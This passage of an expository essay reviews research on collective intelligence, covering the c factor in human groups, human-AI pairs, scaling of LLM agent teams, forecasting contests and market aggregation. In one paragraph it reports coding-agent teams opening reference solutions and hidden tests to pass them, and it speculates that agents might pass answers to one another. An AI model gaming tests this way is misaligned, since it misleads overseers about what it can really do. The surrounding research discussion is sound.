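which makes the loading 0.8. Dividing the rest of the first column by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.6 for the route, 0.5 for ideas and 0.4 for copying. Two correlations remain as a check. The loadings predict 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 between route and copying, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 between ideas and copying, and both match. Real tables never fit this neatly, so statisticians look for the loadings that come closest.

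The square of a task's loading is the share of the differences between teams on that task that the factor explains. Here the shares are 64%, 36%, 25% and 16%, an average of 35%. Researchers often report a higher figure. They find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between teams, and divide its variance by the total variance of all the tasks. This gives 50% here, because the sum also includes variation specific to each task, including luck. The method would give 25% even for four unrelated tasks.

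### Forty groups and a game of checkers

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. They proposed that a single factor, the *c factor*, underlies this ability, and tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a moral judgment, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer.

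All ten correlations between the five tasks were positive, averaging 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variance by the generous method and 31% by the stricter one, and the next factor explained 18%. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor typically explains 30–50%. The 43% follows almost directly from the average correlation. If n tasks all correlate at r, the generous method gives (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is 42% for five tasks with r = 0.28 and 20% for five uncorrelated tasks.

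A group's c score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the most intelligent member's intelligence. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. Among 63 people who did this task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33, but the average intelligence of a group's members didn't significantly predict how well the group did (r = 0.18). When the model included both c and average intelligence, only c was a significant predictor.

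Across both studies, Woolley and colleagues looked for features that went with a high c:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Highest intelligence of any member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average social perceptiveness | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

They measured social perceptiveness with a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Women scored higher on it than men, which largely explains the link between c and the proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was talking. This link is the strongest of the five, but it accounts for only 17% of the differences in c. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c.

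The first study is too small to support the common summary of these results, that a group's intelligence has little to do with its members' intelligence. With 40 groups, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.14 to 0.47.

The defenders' largest body of evidence comes from Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combines 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor, c, explained 44% of the variance, both almost the same as in 2010. The best predictor of c was how the group collaborated, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This ranking doesn't establish what causes a high c, because groups weren't randomly assigned to collaborate well or badly, and a group that is doing well may find it easier to collaborate.

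### Bored groups and busy members

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that there was too little support for a c factor. Their main objection was that the factor explains very little of the variation in performance on many of the tasks.

The collective intelligence factor, *c*, explains little of the difference between groups on some tasks. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists the factor's loadings for eight samples. In Woolley and colleagues' second study, moral reasoning had a loading of 0.11, which means the factor explained about 1% of the differences between groups on that task. It explained 5% for the shopping trip, 37% for the visual puzzles, and an average of 22% across ten tasks. But Rowe and colleagues point out that *g*, the general factor in individual intelligence, can look just as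 weak by this standard. When they gave 85 students a short intelligence test, a single factor fitted the results very well but explained only 30% of the variance.

Credé and Howardson also thought that groups which weren't trying might have inflated the correlations. A small number of such groups could do this. Suppose scores on different tasks are uncorrelated among groups that make an effort, but one group in ten is bored and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Across the whole sample, each pair of tasks will then correlate at 0.26, about what Woolley and colleagues found.

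The other suspected artefact comes from *nested* data, meaning that each group's scores come from the same few people. A fast reader will help a group with the crossword, the shopping list and the typing, so the three scores rise together even if the group has no ability beyond its members'. According to Rowe and colleagues, simulations by Credé and Howardson showed that removing the members' contributions could eliminate most of what the group tasks had in common.

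In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that their critics had misread the loadings and that the data didn't support either artefact, though they agreed that the measures needed improving. The earlier finding that motivation didn't predict c is some evidence for their view.

How much these objections matter depends on what c is meant to measure. Nested data are a problem only for the claim that c goes beyond the members' abilities, since a group made up of capable people is still capable. Low effort, however, is a problem for any measure of capability. Everitt and colleagues compared what language models did with what they could have done, to avoid confusing a weak system with one that wasn't trying. The c score has no such correction, so an unmotivated group of experts could get the same score as a motivated group of beginners.

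### Smart groups or smart people

In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 26, 40 and 40 groups, and they too found a large first factor. But Rowe and colleagues report that members' average intelligence accounted for more than 80% of the variance in the group scores, and that Bates and Gupta considered the relationship "indistinguishable from 100%". On this view, *c* is *g* measured in several people at once. Social perceptiveness, turn-taking and the proportion of women were not significantly related to the factor.

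The gap between a correlation of 0.15 and a nearly perfect one is hard to explain. Statistics may account for part of it, since Bates and Gupta combined two of their studies in a model that allows for measurement error, which raises correlations. The choice of tasks may account for more. Rowe and colleagues noticed that tasks taken from established intelligence tests correlated most strongly with one another, and that Bates and Gupta's battery included such tasks. These tasks presumably favour groups whose members are good at intelligence tests, while typing a text together or negotiating a shopping trip leaves more room for other skills.

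Average intelligence may also be the wrong summary of a group's members, because it counts someone who never speaks as much as someone who does all the work. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, performance on the visual puzzles correlated significantly with the cleverest member's intelligence (r = 0.33) but not with the average (r = 0.19), perhaps because the others let that member solve them.

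Rowe and colleagues used a meta-analysis to test how well c predicts performance on tasks outside the battery. Across eight samples totaling 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), and results varied widely between samples. Only four studies, covering 366 groups, took account of members' intelligence. In those, average intelligence had almost no correlation with performance on the outside tasks (0.06). This would favor c, but three earlier meta-analyses of work teams and laboratory groups had found a correlation of 0.28 between average intelligence and group performance, about as high as the new figure for c. It seems more likely that the 366 groups were unusual than that the older literature was wrong.

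Rowe and colleagues calculated that about four in five of the samples were also too small. A study needs about 115 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. They put the chance for the original study, which had 40 groups, at 37%.

### Who finds the factor

Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples that had been tested for c. All 12 from Woolley and her co-authors supported it, while other researchers partly or completely failed to reproduce it in all seven of theirs. This pattern is worrying, but it does not necessarily mean bias, because the two groups of researchers used different tasks. The 2021 analysis of 22 studies can't settle the matter because, as *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out, all 22 came from the team that did the analysis, about half were unpublished, and the analysis left out published work by others that mostly conflicts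 with its findings.

The choice of tasks can matter a great deal, as the dispute over online groups shows. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis had 86 groups work by text chat and found no c factor. In their LSE article *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, they suggest that the original factor reflects skill at working face to face. Yet in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), Engel, Woolley and colleagues found a first factor that explained 41% of the variance in groups using text and 49% in groups that met in person.

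Barlow and Dennis's first factor explained 42% of the variance, but this is weak evidence of a successful replication because they used only three tasks. With three tasks, the first factor would explain 33% even if the tasks were unrelated, and 42% if every pair correlated at only 0.13. A percentage of variance therefore means little unless the researcher also states the number of tasks.

Graf, Gimpel and Barlow's *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams* pooled 13 studies with 745 teams and sorted the tasks into five types. The average correlation between types was close to zero, and the first factor explained only 17% of the variance. The paper proposed three factors instead: generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks. But each factor consists almost entirely of one type of task, with a loading of about 0.9 or more, so the factors are little more than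 relabelled task types. The near-zero average is also hard to reconcile with Rowe and colleagues' finding, from many of the same studies, that 95% of the correlations between tasks were positive. Graf and colleagues adjusted their figures for how the groups communicated, which may have removed much of what the tasks had in common.

Some of the same researchers later compared 21 experiments and found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and not for open-ended ones, such as settling a conflict or making a plan.

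Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of students on well-structured problems. They replaced the eyes test, which partly measures vocabulary and on which many people score near the maximum, with a different emotion-recognition test. The paper's full title describes the recipe for a successful pair as "equal parts cognitive ability and confidence plus a pinch of social sensitivity". This is a plausible middle position for puzzles with right answers, though results from pairs can't show how larger groups divide their work.

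### Memory, attention and reasoning

Spearman's successors described individual intelligence as a hierarchy, with narrower abilities beneath a general one. Researchers on both sides of the dispute have now moved towards a similar view of groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors, resembling acquired knowledge and the ability to solve new problems, fitted their results better than one. But they had only 29 groups, which is very few for choosing between such models.

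*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, November 2025) reanalysed the 22 studies and favoured a hierarchy with three parts: collective memory, attention and reasoning. These come from a theory, described in *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, that the three processes underlie a group's ability to solve problems over time. A group could do one of these well and another badly. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, the cooks might know who remembers the regulars' allergies and who is watching the oven, but struggle to decide what to drop from the menu when the fish doesn't arrive.

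The three-part model fitted better than the alternatives, especially in established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knew what. This supports the model, which predicts that strangers should have little collective memory. But Kommol and colleagues used the same groups as the 2021 analysis, so their result doesn't answer the complaint that the evidence comes from one team. The model also still includes the general factor, with the three parts beneath it. A more severe test could give strangers a list of one another's expertise. If the model is right, their scores should rise mainly on tasks that depend on memory.

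### What a c score leaves out

A c score compares a group with other groups, so it doesn't show whether the members would have done better alone or whether their discussion helped. Blanchard and colleagues' pairs solved 80% of the visual puzzles, while the average student working alone solved 69%, but the average student is easier to beat than the better member of each pair. A group can even beat its best member without any teamwork. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Michal Kosinski and others, in which people took an intelligence test alone and a computer then chose the most common answer in randomly assembled sets of twelve. The members of a set never spoke to each other, but the sets had an IQ of 145, compared with an average of 122 for the individuals.

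The score also depends on the sample. Researchers usually set the average at zero, so if every group became twice as good at everything, no group's score would change.

More importantly for the study of collective agency, the experimenter chose every task. A group with a very high c will plan a shopping trip very well if asked, but its score can't be used to predict whether it would continue the task or do something else if the experimenter left.

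### Moving from a small group to a market

Almost all the groups in these studies had between two and six members who could talk to one another, so the studies don't support equating the c factor with the collective intelligence of a market or a website, as people sometimes do. Someone who wants to extend the c factor to larger collectives would have to find it in them.

Identifying a general factor of capability would require many comparable collectives, because the factor is a pattern in the differences between them. A researcher who tests a single stock exchange once cannot calculate any correlations. Testing the same exchange every month would produce some, but they would describe how its results vary over time, which may differ from how results vary between exchanges. For example, a swimmer's times in two strokes may rise and fall together with tiredness, while across swimmers the two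 could be unrelated.

The collectives would also have to attempt the same varied tasks. An experimenter can ask three students to brainstorm and then to type, but can't assign tasks to a market in this way. A prediction market will produce a probability for almost any event if someone offers a contract on it, but every such contract tests forecasting, so doing well on many of them would be evidence of only a narrow skill.

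Even a strong general factor might only reflect size. The largest of fifty online platforms will probably have the most experts, the most data and the most people awake at any hour, so it may come first at nearly everything. To rule this out, a researcher would need to compare platforms of similar size with similarly able members, and then show that the score still predicted performance on tasks outside the battery. Changing membership is another difficulty, because a platform may lose many of its users between tasks, whereas the same three people took every test in Woolley and colleagues' first study.

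Software can produce a misleading factor in the same way. Suppose half the teams in a sample have a powerful language model and the other half have none. The teams with the model will do better on most tasks, so a large first factor will appear even if no team collaborates well. Bates and Gupta's result was already a reason to measure each member alone before crediting the group, and those measurements should include the model.

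## Measuring what people and AI systems achieve together

Anyone deciding whether a person and an AI system should work together needs a baseline, and the baseline they choose can change the decision.

Suppose Ada and an AI system answer 100 questions from readers at the library's enquiry desk and get 74 right. The scores in this table are invented.

| Who answers the same questions | Right answers | How the pair's 74 compares |
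|---|---|---|
| Ada alone | 60 | 14 better |
| The AI alone | 70 | 4 better |
| Both separately, with a clerk averaging the probabilities they give | 76 | 2 worse |
| The AI alone, with as much computing as the pair used | 78 | 4 worse |

The pair does better than Ada alone, so the AI helps her. That is the comparison that matters if the library must have a librarian at the desk. The pair also does better than the AI alone. Researchers call it *human-AI synergy* when a pair outperforms both of its members, a looser use of "synergy" than the one in information theory. But a simple calculation could have combined Ada's and the AI's answers better than their conversation did, and the library would have done better still by spending more on computing and leaving Ada out.

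How much a pair could gain depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose Ada answers 60% of the questions correctly and the AI answers 70%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of the questions, so someone who always knew whom to believe would score 88%. If Ada also misses every question the AI misses, choosing between their answers cannot yield more than 70%.

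### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older AI systems that classified or predicted things. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. Human-AI pairs did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Pairs fell short of that second standard on tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something than on decision tasks.

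Pairs did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A plausible reason is that people who know a subject well can tell when to ignore the AI's advice, while people who know it less well sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

The same researchers have since had AI agents repeat the exercise for generative AI. The agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, and will add new studies as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35).

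Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. Using the better of two scores as the baseline also sets it slightly too high, because luck partly decides which score is better. If a person and an AI were equally good and each score came from 50 trials, the higher score would exceed their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, which is too little to explain a shortfall of 0.35.

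In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance most when the AI was the stronger partner. That result compares the pair with the person alone, while the 2024 finding compared the pair with the better partner, so the two findings don't conflict. For example, a weak chess player who consults a strong program will play far better than they would alone and still lose to the program.

Pairs whose partners handled different parts of the task did better on both comparisons. The experiments didn't assign this division of work at random, so tasks that are easy to divide may suit pairs better. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, although a second AI agent, built on a different family of models, mostly agreed with the first.

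### Ability alone and ability with AI

An average gain doesn't show who benefits or why. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. They adapted *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that places people and questions on one scale. In its simplest form,

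ln(P(right) / P(wrong)) = ability − difficulty.

The model gives each person two ability scores, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. It estimates these scores and the difficulty of each question jointly from everyone's answers.

Raw scores would be misleading about who collaborates well. Suppose the AI raises two people's ability equally, by 1 on this scale. Someone who had a 50% chance of answering correctly now has a 73% chance, a gain of 23 percentage points, while someone who had a 95% chance now has a 98% chance, a gain of only 3 points.

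People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama raised them by 16. Both kinds of pair scored higher than either member alone. The two models were 32 points apart alone but only about six points apart when paired with people, so a ranking of models by their solo scores can be a poor guide to which one works better with people.

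A model that gave each person separate abilities for doing physics alone and with an AI predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, which suggests that they are largely separate. However, most participants had answered only three questions alone, and among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64, so the two may overlap considerably. Even on that estimate, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability alone.

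Riedl and Weidmann also report that AI narrowed the gap between the best and worst performers by 59%, but this figure is the drop in variance, which is measured in squared units. The standard deviation, which is closer to what people mean by a gap, fell by 35%, from about 1.18 to 0.76.

People did better with the AI even on questions that it couldn't answer alone, so copying its answers can't fully explain their gains. For comparison, the researchers applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply. Those people did worse than people working alone on every question where the advice was wrong. Conversation seems to let people catch errors, or draw out knowledge that the AI didn't use at first.

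A stricter baseline would replace the person with a fixed script that asks the AI to check its reasoning and try again. An AI that answers a question wrong on its first attempt might get it right on its third, no matter who is asking. If the script did as well as people did, the gain would come from the extra attempts rather than from anything people know.

To find out what good collaborators do differently, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages for *theory of mind*, here meaning reasoning about what the AI knows and needs to be told. For example, a person might notice that the AI can't see a diagram and describe it. Higher scores went with better results when people worked with AI, but not clearly when they worked alone. This resembles the link between social perceptiveness and the c factor in human groups. However, the estimate for working alone is very uncertain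 (0.40, with plausible values from −0.16 to 0.99), which weakens the evidence for a difference. People who write clear messages might also get better answers without thinking about what the AI knows.

### Several agents against one

A team of AI agents uses more computing than one agent, so beating one agent proves little unless both have the same budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four, and allowed a single agent more steps to make up for the team's extra members. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested four team designs:

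- *Independent* agents work separately, and a program joins their results together.
- *Centralised* agents report to a coordinator that divides the work and checks it.
- *Decentralised* agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- *Hybrid* teams have a coordinator but also let members talk to one another.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
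| Searching the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Teams excelled at financial analysis because it divides easily, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third had useful work to do.

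Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise, since the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and design. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage because their program joined the members' answers without comparing them, so they couldn't cancel errors by voting.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent's success rate on a task reaches about 45%. The table fits this rule loosely. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office work, where single agents scored 63%, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34%. The full statistical model explains 37% of the variation in held-out results, but it correctly identifies the best design 87% of the time, which is what most people building such a system would want from it.

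They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that failed coordination causes. The teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

Later work has mostly supported using a strict baseline. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require linking several facts, single agents did at least as well as the teams, except when they had trouble using all the material they were given. Many of the gains that other researchers had credited to teamwork probably came from extra computation.

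### Why a larger team may not know more

Ten agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two agents correlate at ρ, averaging the estimates of N agents is only as good as averaging those of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent agents and a thousand are worth 4.98. No number of further agents would bring the total to more than five.

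*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a related measurement. The effect is named after an engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when others pull too. An investigator uses a small pilot to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether that number has a ceiling or keeps growing with the team. If there is a ceiling, the investigator could try mixing different models before paying for more copies of one.

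Adding agents can also reduce performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance first rose with the number of agents and then fell. On logic and abstract algebra, accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B fell by 27% when the number of agents increased from one to eight, because the agents' conflicting reasoning interfered with one another's work.

Communication also takes more effort as teams grow. Eight agents form 28 pairs, sixteen form 120, and a thousand form 499,500. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured how coding teams handle this. As teams grew beyond eight members, messages to a named colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

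### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Even so, some of the largest teams have done remarkable work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Translating such a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, is a huge job. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced in September that the company's Claude agents had done it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

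Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second attempt with 1,000 agents and a newer model.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | about 6 billion tokens | about a third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about a seventh as long |
| Coordination | a special platform, and direction from a researcher | a general-purpose database, and one lead agent with 999 helpers |

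The November team was about nine times as fast, but the comparison can't show how much of that came from its size, because it also used a better model. It started with a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 results the September team had already proved. Anthropic calls the run a toy experiment. The run is stronger evidence that such a team can organise itself with ordinary tools than that a thousand agents are better than fifty.

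An equal-budget comparison would be hard to run at this scale. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do 28,700 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent more than three years. The single agent might eventually write a better proof, but waiting that long would be impractical. For work like this, the time a team saves is part of its capability, and a baseline that equalises only computing does not account for it.

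Formalising a proof also suits a large team unusually well. The work divides into thousands of statements, and Lean rejects any faulty step before another agent can build on it. A team writing a government's economic policy would have no such checker. Even with Lean, Anthropic's early attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. When 100 agents shared one computer, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

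The division into one lead and 999 helpers probably also helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results. They have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes two other large efforts. A group of about 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and nobody tried the problem with a single agent. People chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and carried ideas from one group to another. Those people were therefore part of the collective that found the proof, and measuring the agents alone would leave out part of what made it capable. Anthropic tested teams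 of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but each extra agent added less. This doesn't contradict the finding that teams often lose when computing is equal, because a larger team uses more computing in the same amount of time.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Forecasting allows a cleaner contest, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly matches ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the contested questions can't get them into the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots score

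100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

and the scores for other outcomes work the same way. Zero is a tie. If the professionals gave the outcome a 60% chance and the bots gave it 54%, the bots score −10.5.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the bots, as if they had given 59.8% to outcomes that the professionals gave 60%. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a modest real advantage.

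A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the ten best. Adding weak bots hurt the team much more than its larger size helped. Professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, so pooling partly explains why the bots nearly tied with them as a team.

In the terms used for human groups, the spring contest also matched a group that could deliberate against a statistical average. Under the rules Metaculus published, the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them over three days. The bots worked separately, and Metaculus combined their answers afterwards.

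Neither team's score shows how well a mixed team would do. Suppose the professionals gave two events probabilities of 80% and 50%, the bots gave them 50% and 80%, and both events happened. The teams would tie, but averaging their forecasts would give 65% for each event and beat both teams by 2.7 points per question. A tie is therefore a good reason to combine people and bots if they make different mistakes, but combining them achieves little more than using the cheaper team if they make the same ones.

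### How quickly the results date

The bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 by spring 2026. A company that kept bots out of its forecasting because of the 2025 result would have been relying on a large gap that nearly closed within a year. On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, by July 2026.

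Research on mixed teams goes out of date just as fast. Riedl and Weidmann published their latest analysis in November 2026, but the better of their two AI models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Current models answer mathematics and physics questions far better, so a human partner has less to add. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 holds, pairs should still outperform people working alone but find it harder to outperform the AI alone. Kim and colleagues couldn't use the same models throughout their comparison, because Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before they added two of the six sets of tasks.

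Stronger models don't necessarily make teams obsolete. If coordination mainly helps where one agent often fails, then as models improve, teams will lose their advantage on today's tasks but gain one on harder tasks that no team could previously attempt. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was out of reach for any team of agents a few years ago. Investigators can keep a result useful for longer by reporting how well each member did alone, because readers can then judge whether the result applies to a new model with a different score.

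### Good at the task, but whose task?

As in the tests of human groups, people chose the tasks for all these teams. The 1,000 agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. The team persisted for more than a day, partly because of this outside prompting. Its success is excellent evidence of capability, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the team would have done without the list.

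As with the agents that guessed numbers, changing the instructions halfway through would be more informative. If the lead announced a different theorem and some helpers kept working on Fermat and recruited others, the researchers' goal would no longer explain the team's behaviour. The same experiment would be pointless with the Metaculus bots, which never interact and so cannot keep one another working towards a goal.

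How a team reaches its score can sometimes be more informative than the score itself. In *When Agents Coordinate*, teams of eight opened an average of 38.8 files per run, but only about fifteen belonged to the team's own work. Most of the others were files such as the reference solution, the hidden tests and the records of other runs. A high score from such a team is little evidence of how well it can program. The goal "pass the tests" may also predict the team's behaviour better than the assigned task, "write the program". But each agent could have learned independently to look for the answers, in which case the goal belongs to the individual agents rather than the team. To test for a team-level goal, the experimenter could block one agent's access to the hidden tests and see whether the others start passing it the answers.

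## Markets, including those where algorithms set prices

Markets are a better place to look for a goal that belongs to the group than the teams in those experiments, because people assigned the teams their tasks and nobody assigns one to a market. But a market's boundary is harder to define. The heater market might include only the shops and their pricing programs, or also the customers and the companies that write the programs. This choice limits which goals are worth testing. High prices could be a goal of the sellers alone, but they hurt many members of a collective that includes the buyers. Economists who ask what a whole economy maximises count everybody, while those who study collusion count only the sellers.

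### Knowledge that nobody holds

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for what markets can do. Much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Nobody holds all of this knowledge, and Hayek thought a central planner's statistics would leave much of it out because they lump unlike things together.

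If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less of it or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. The substitutes become scarcer too, and their users also adjust. Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market", because each person's limited view overlaps with other people's.

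This claim is about capability, and it compares the market with a single authority that plans the whole economy. Hayek argued for it without measuring anything, and conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect. A planner today could process far more statistics than one in 1945, but that answers only part of the argument, because much of what the shipper knows never gets into the statistics. Hayek's account doesn't attribute a goal to the market. The tin goes to whoever will pay most for it and serves the buyers' ends.

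### The sum that a market maximises

Mathematical economists have nevertheless shown that a market can look as if it were maximising something. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, studied perfectly competitive markets in equilibrium, where supply meets demand. He proved that such an equilibrium gives the highest possible value, with the available resources and technology, of

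α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility of consumer i and αᵢ is that consumer's weight. The collective model of a household has the same form.

A consumer buys each good until the last pound spent on it adds as much utility as the last pound spent on anything else. That amount, λᵢ, is consumer i's *marginal utility of income*. One more unit of good j, at price pⱼ, therefore adds λᵢpⱼ to their utility. A planner handing out the goods to maximise the weighted sum would stop when one more unit of good j would add the same amount to the sum whoever received it, so αᵢλᵢpⱼ must be equal for everyone. It is equal if αᵢ = 1/λᵢ, so with these weights the planner would choose the same allocation as the market.

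An extra pound usually matters less to a rich person, so a rich person gets a larger weight. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the theorem, concludes that the desires of those with the least need count most. That conclusion depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, which the theorem doesn't require. If we doubled every number in Ada's utility function, her λ would double and her weight would halve, but the market outcome would stay the same.

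To find the weights, Negishi lowers the weight of anyone whose share of the goods would cost more than their income and raises the weight of anyone whose share would cost less. He proves that at least one set of weights needs no correction. A change in incomes will generally change the weights and therefore the market's apparent goal.

### Two people and their bread

Suppose Ada always spends 80% of her income on bread and Ben spends 20% of his, and both spend the rest on cheese.

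| Ada's income | Ben's income | Spent on bread | The market demands like one consumer who spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £50 | £40 + £10 = £50 | 50% on bread |
| £80 | £20 | £64 + £4 = £68 | 68% on bread |
| £20 | £80 | £16 + £16 = £32 | 32% on bread |

Someone who saw only the total sales might think the market had acquired a taste for bread, although neither person's tastes have changed. In this example, Negishi's weights are the two incomes. Ada's habits follow from the utility function 0.8 ln(bread) + 0.2 ln(cheese), for which an extra pound is worth 1 divided by her income. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) describes another two-person economy in which each consumer's weight equals her share of total income.

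A single imaginary consumer represents Ada and Ben perfectly as long as their shares of income stay fixed. If the shares change along with prices, there may be no such consumer. Suppose bread costs £2 and cheese £1 in a year when Ada has £80 and Ben has £20. Together they buy 34 loaves and 32 cheeses. The next year, the prices swap and so do the incomes, and they buy 32 loaves and 34 cheeses. Each year they spend £100, although the other year's basket would have cost £98. By the test of revealed preference, no single utility function fits both years, even though Ada and Ben are each consistent.

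In a real economy, incomes do change with prices, because people earn money by selling things, including their work. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little we can then infer about the market from the rationality of its members. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their theorem in terms of *excess demand*, which is what people want to buy minus what they already own. The market's excess demand inherits only three properties from individuals:

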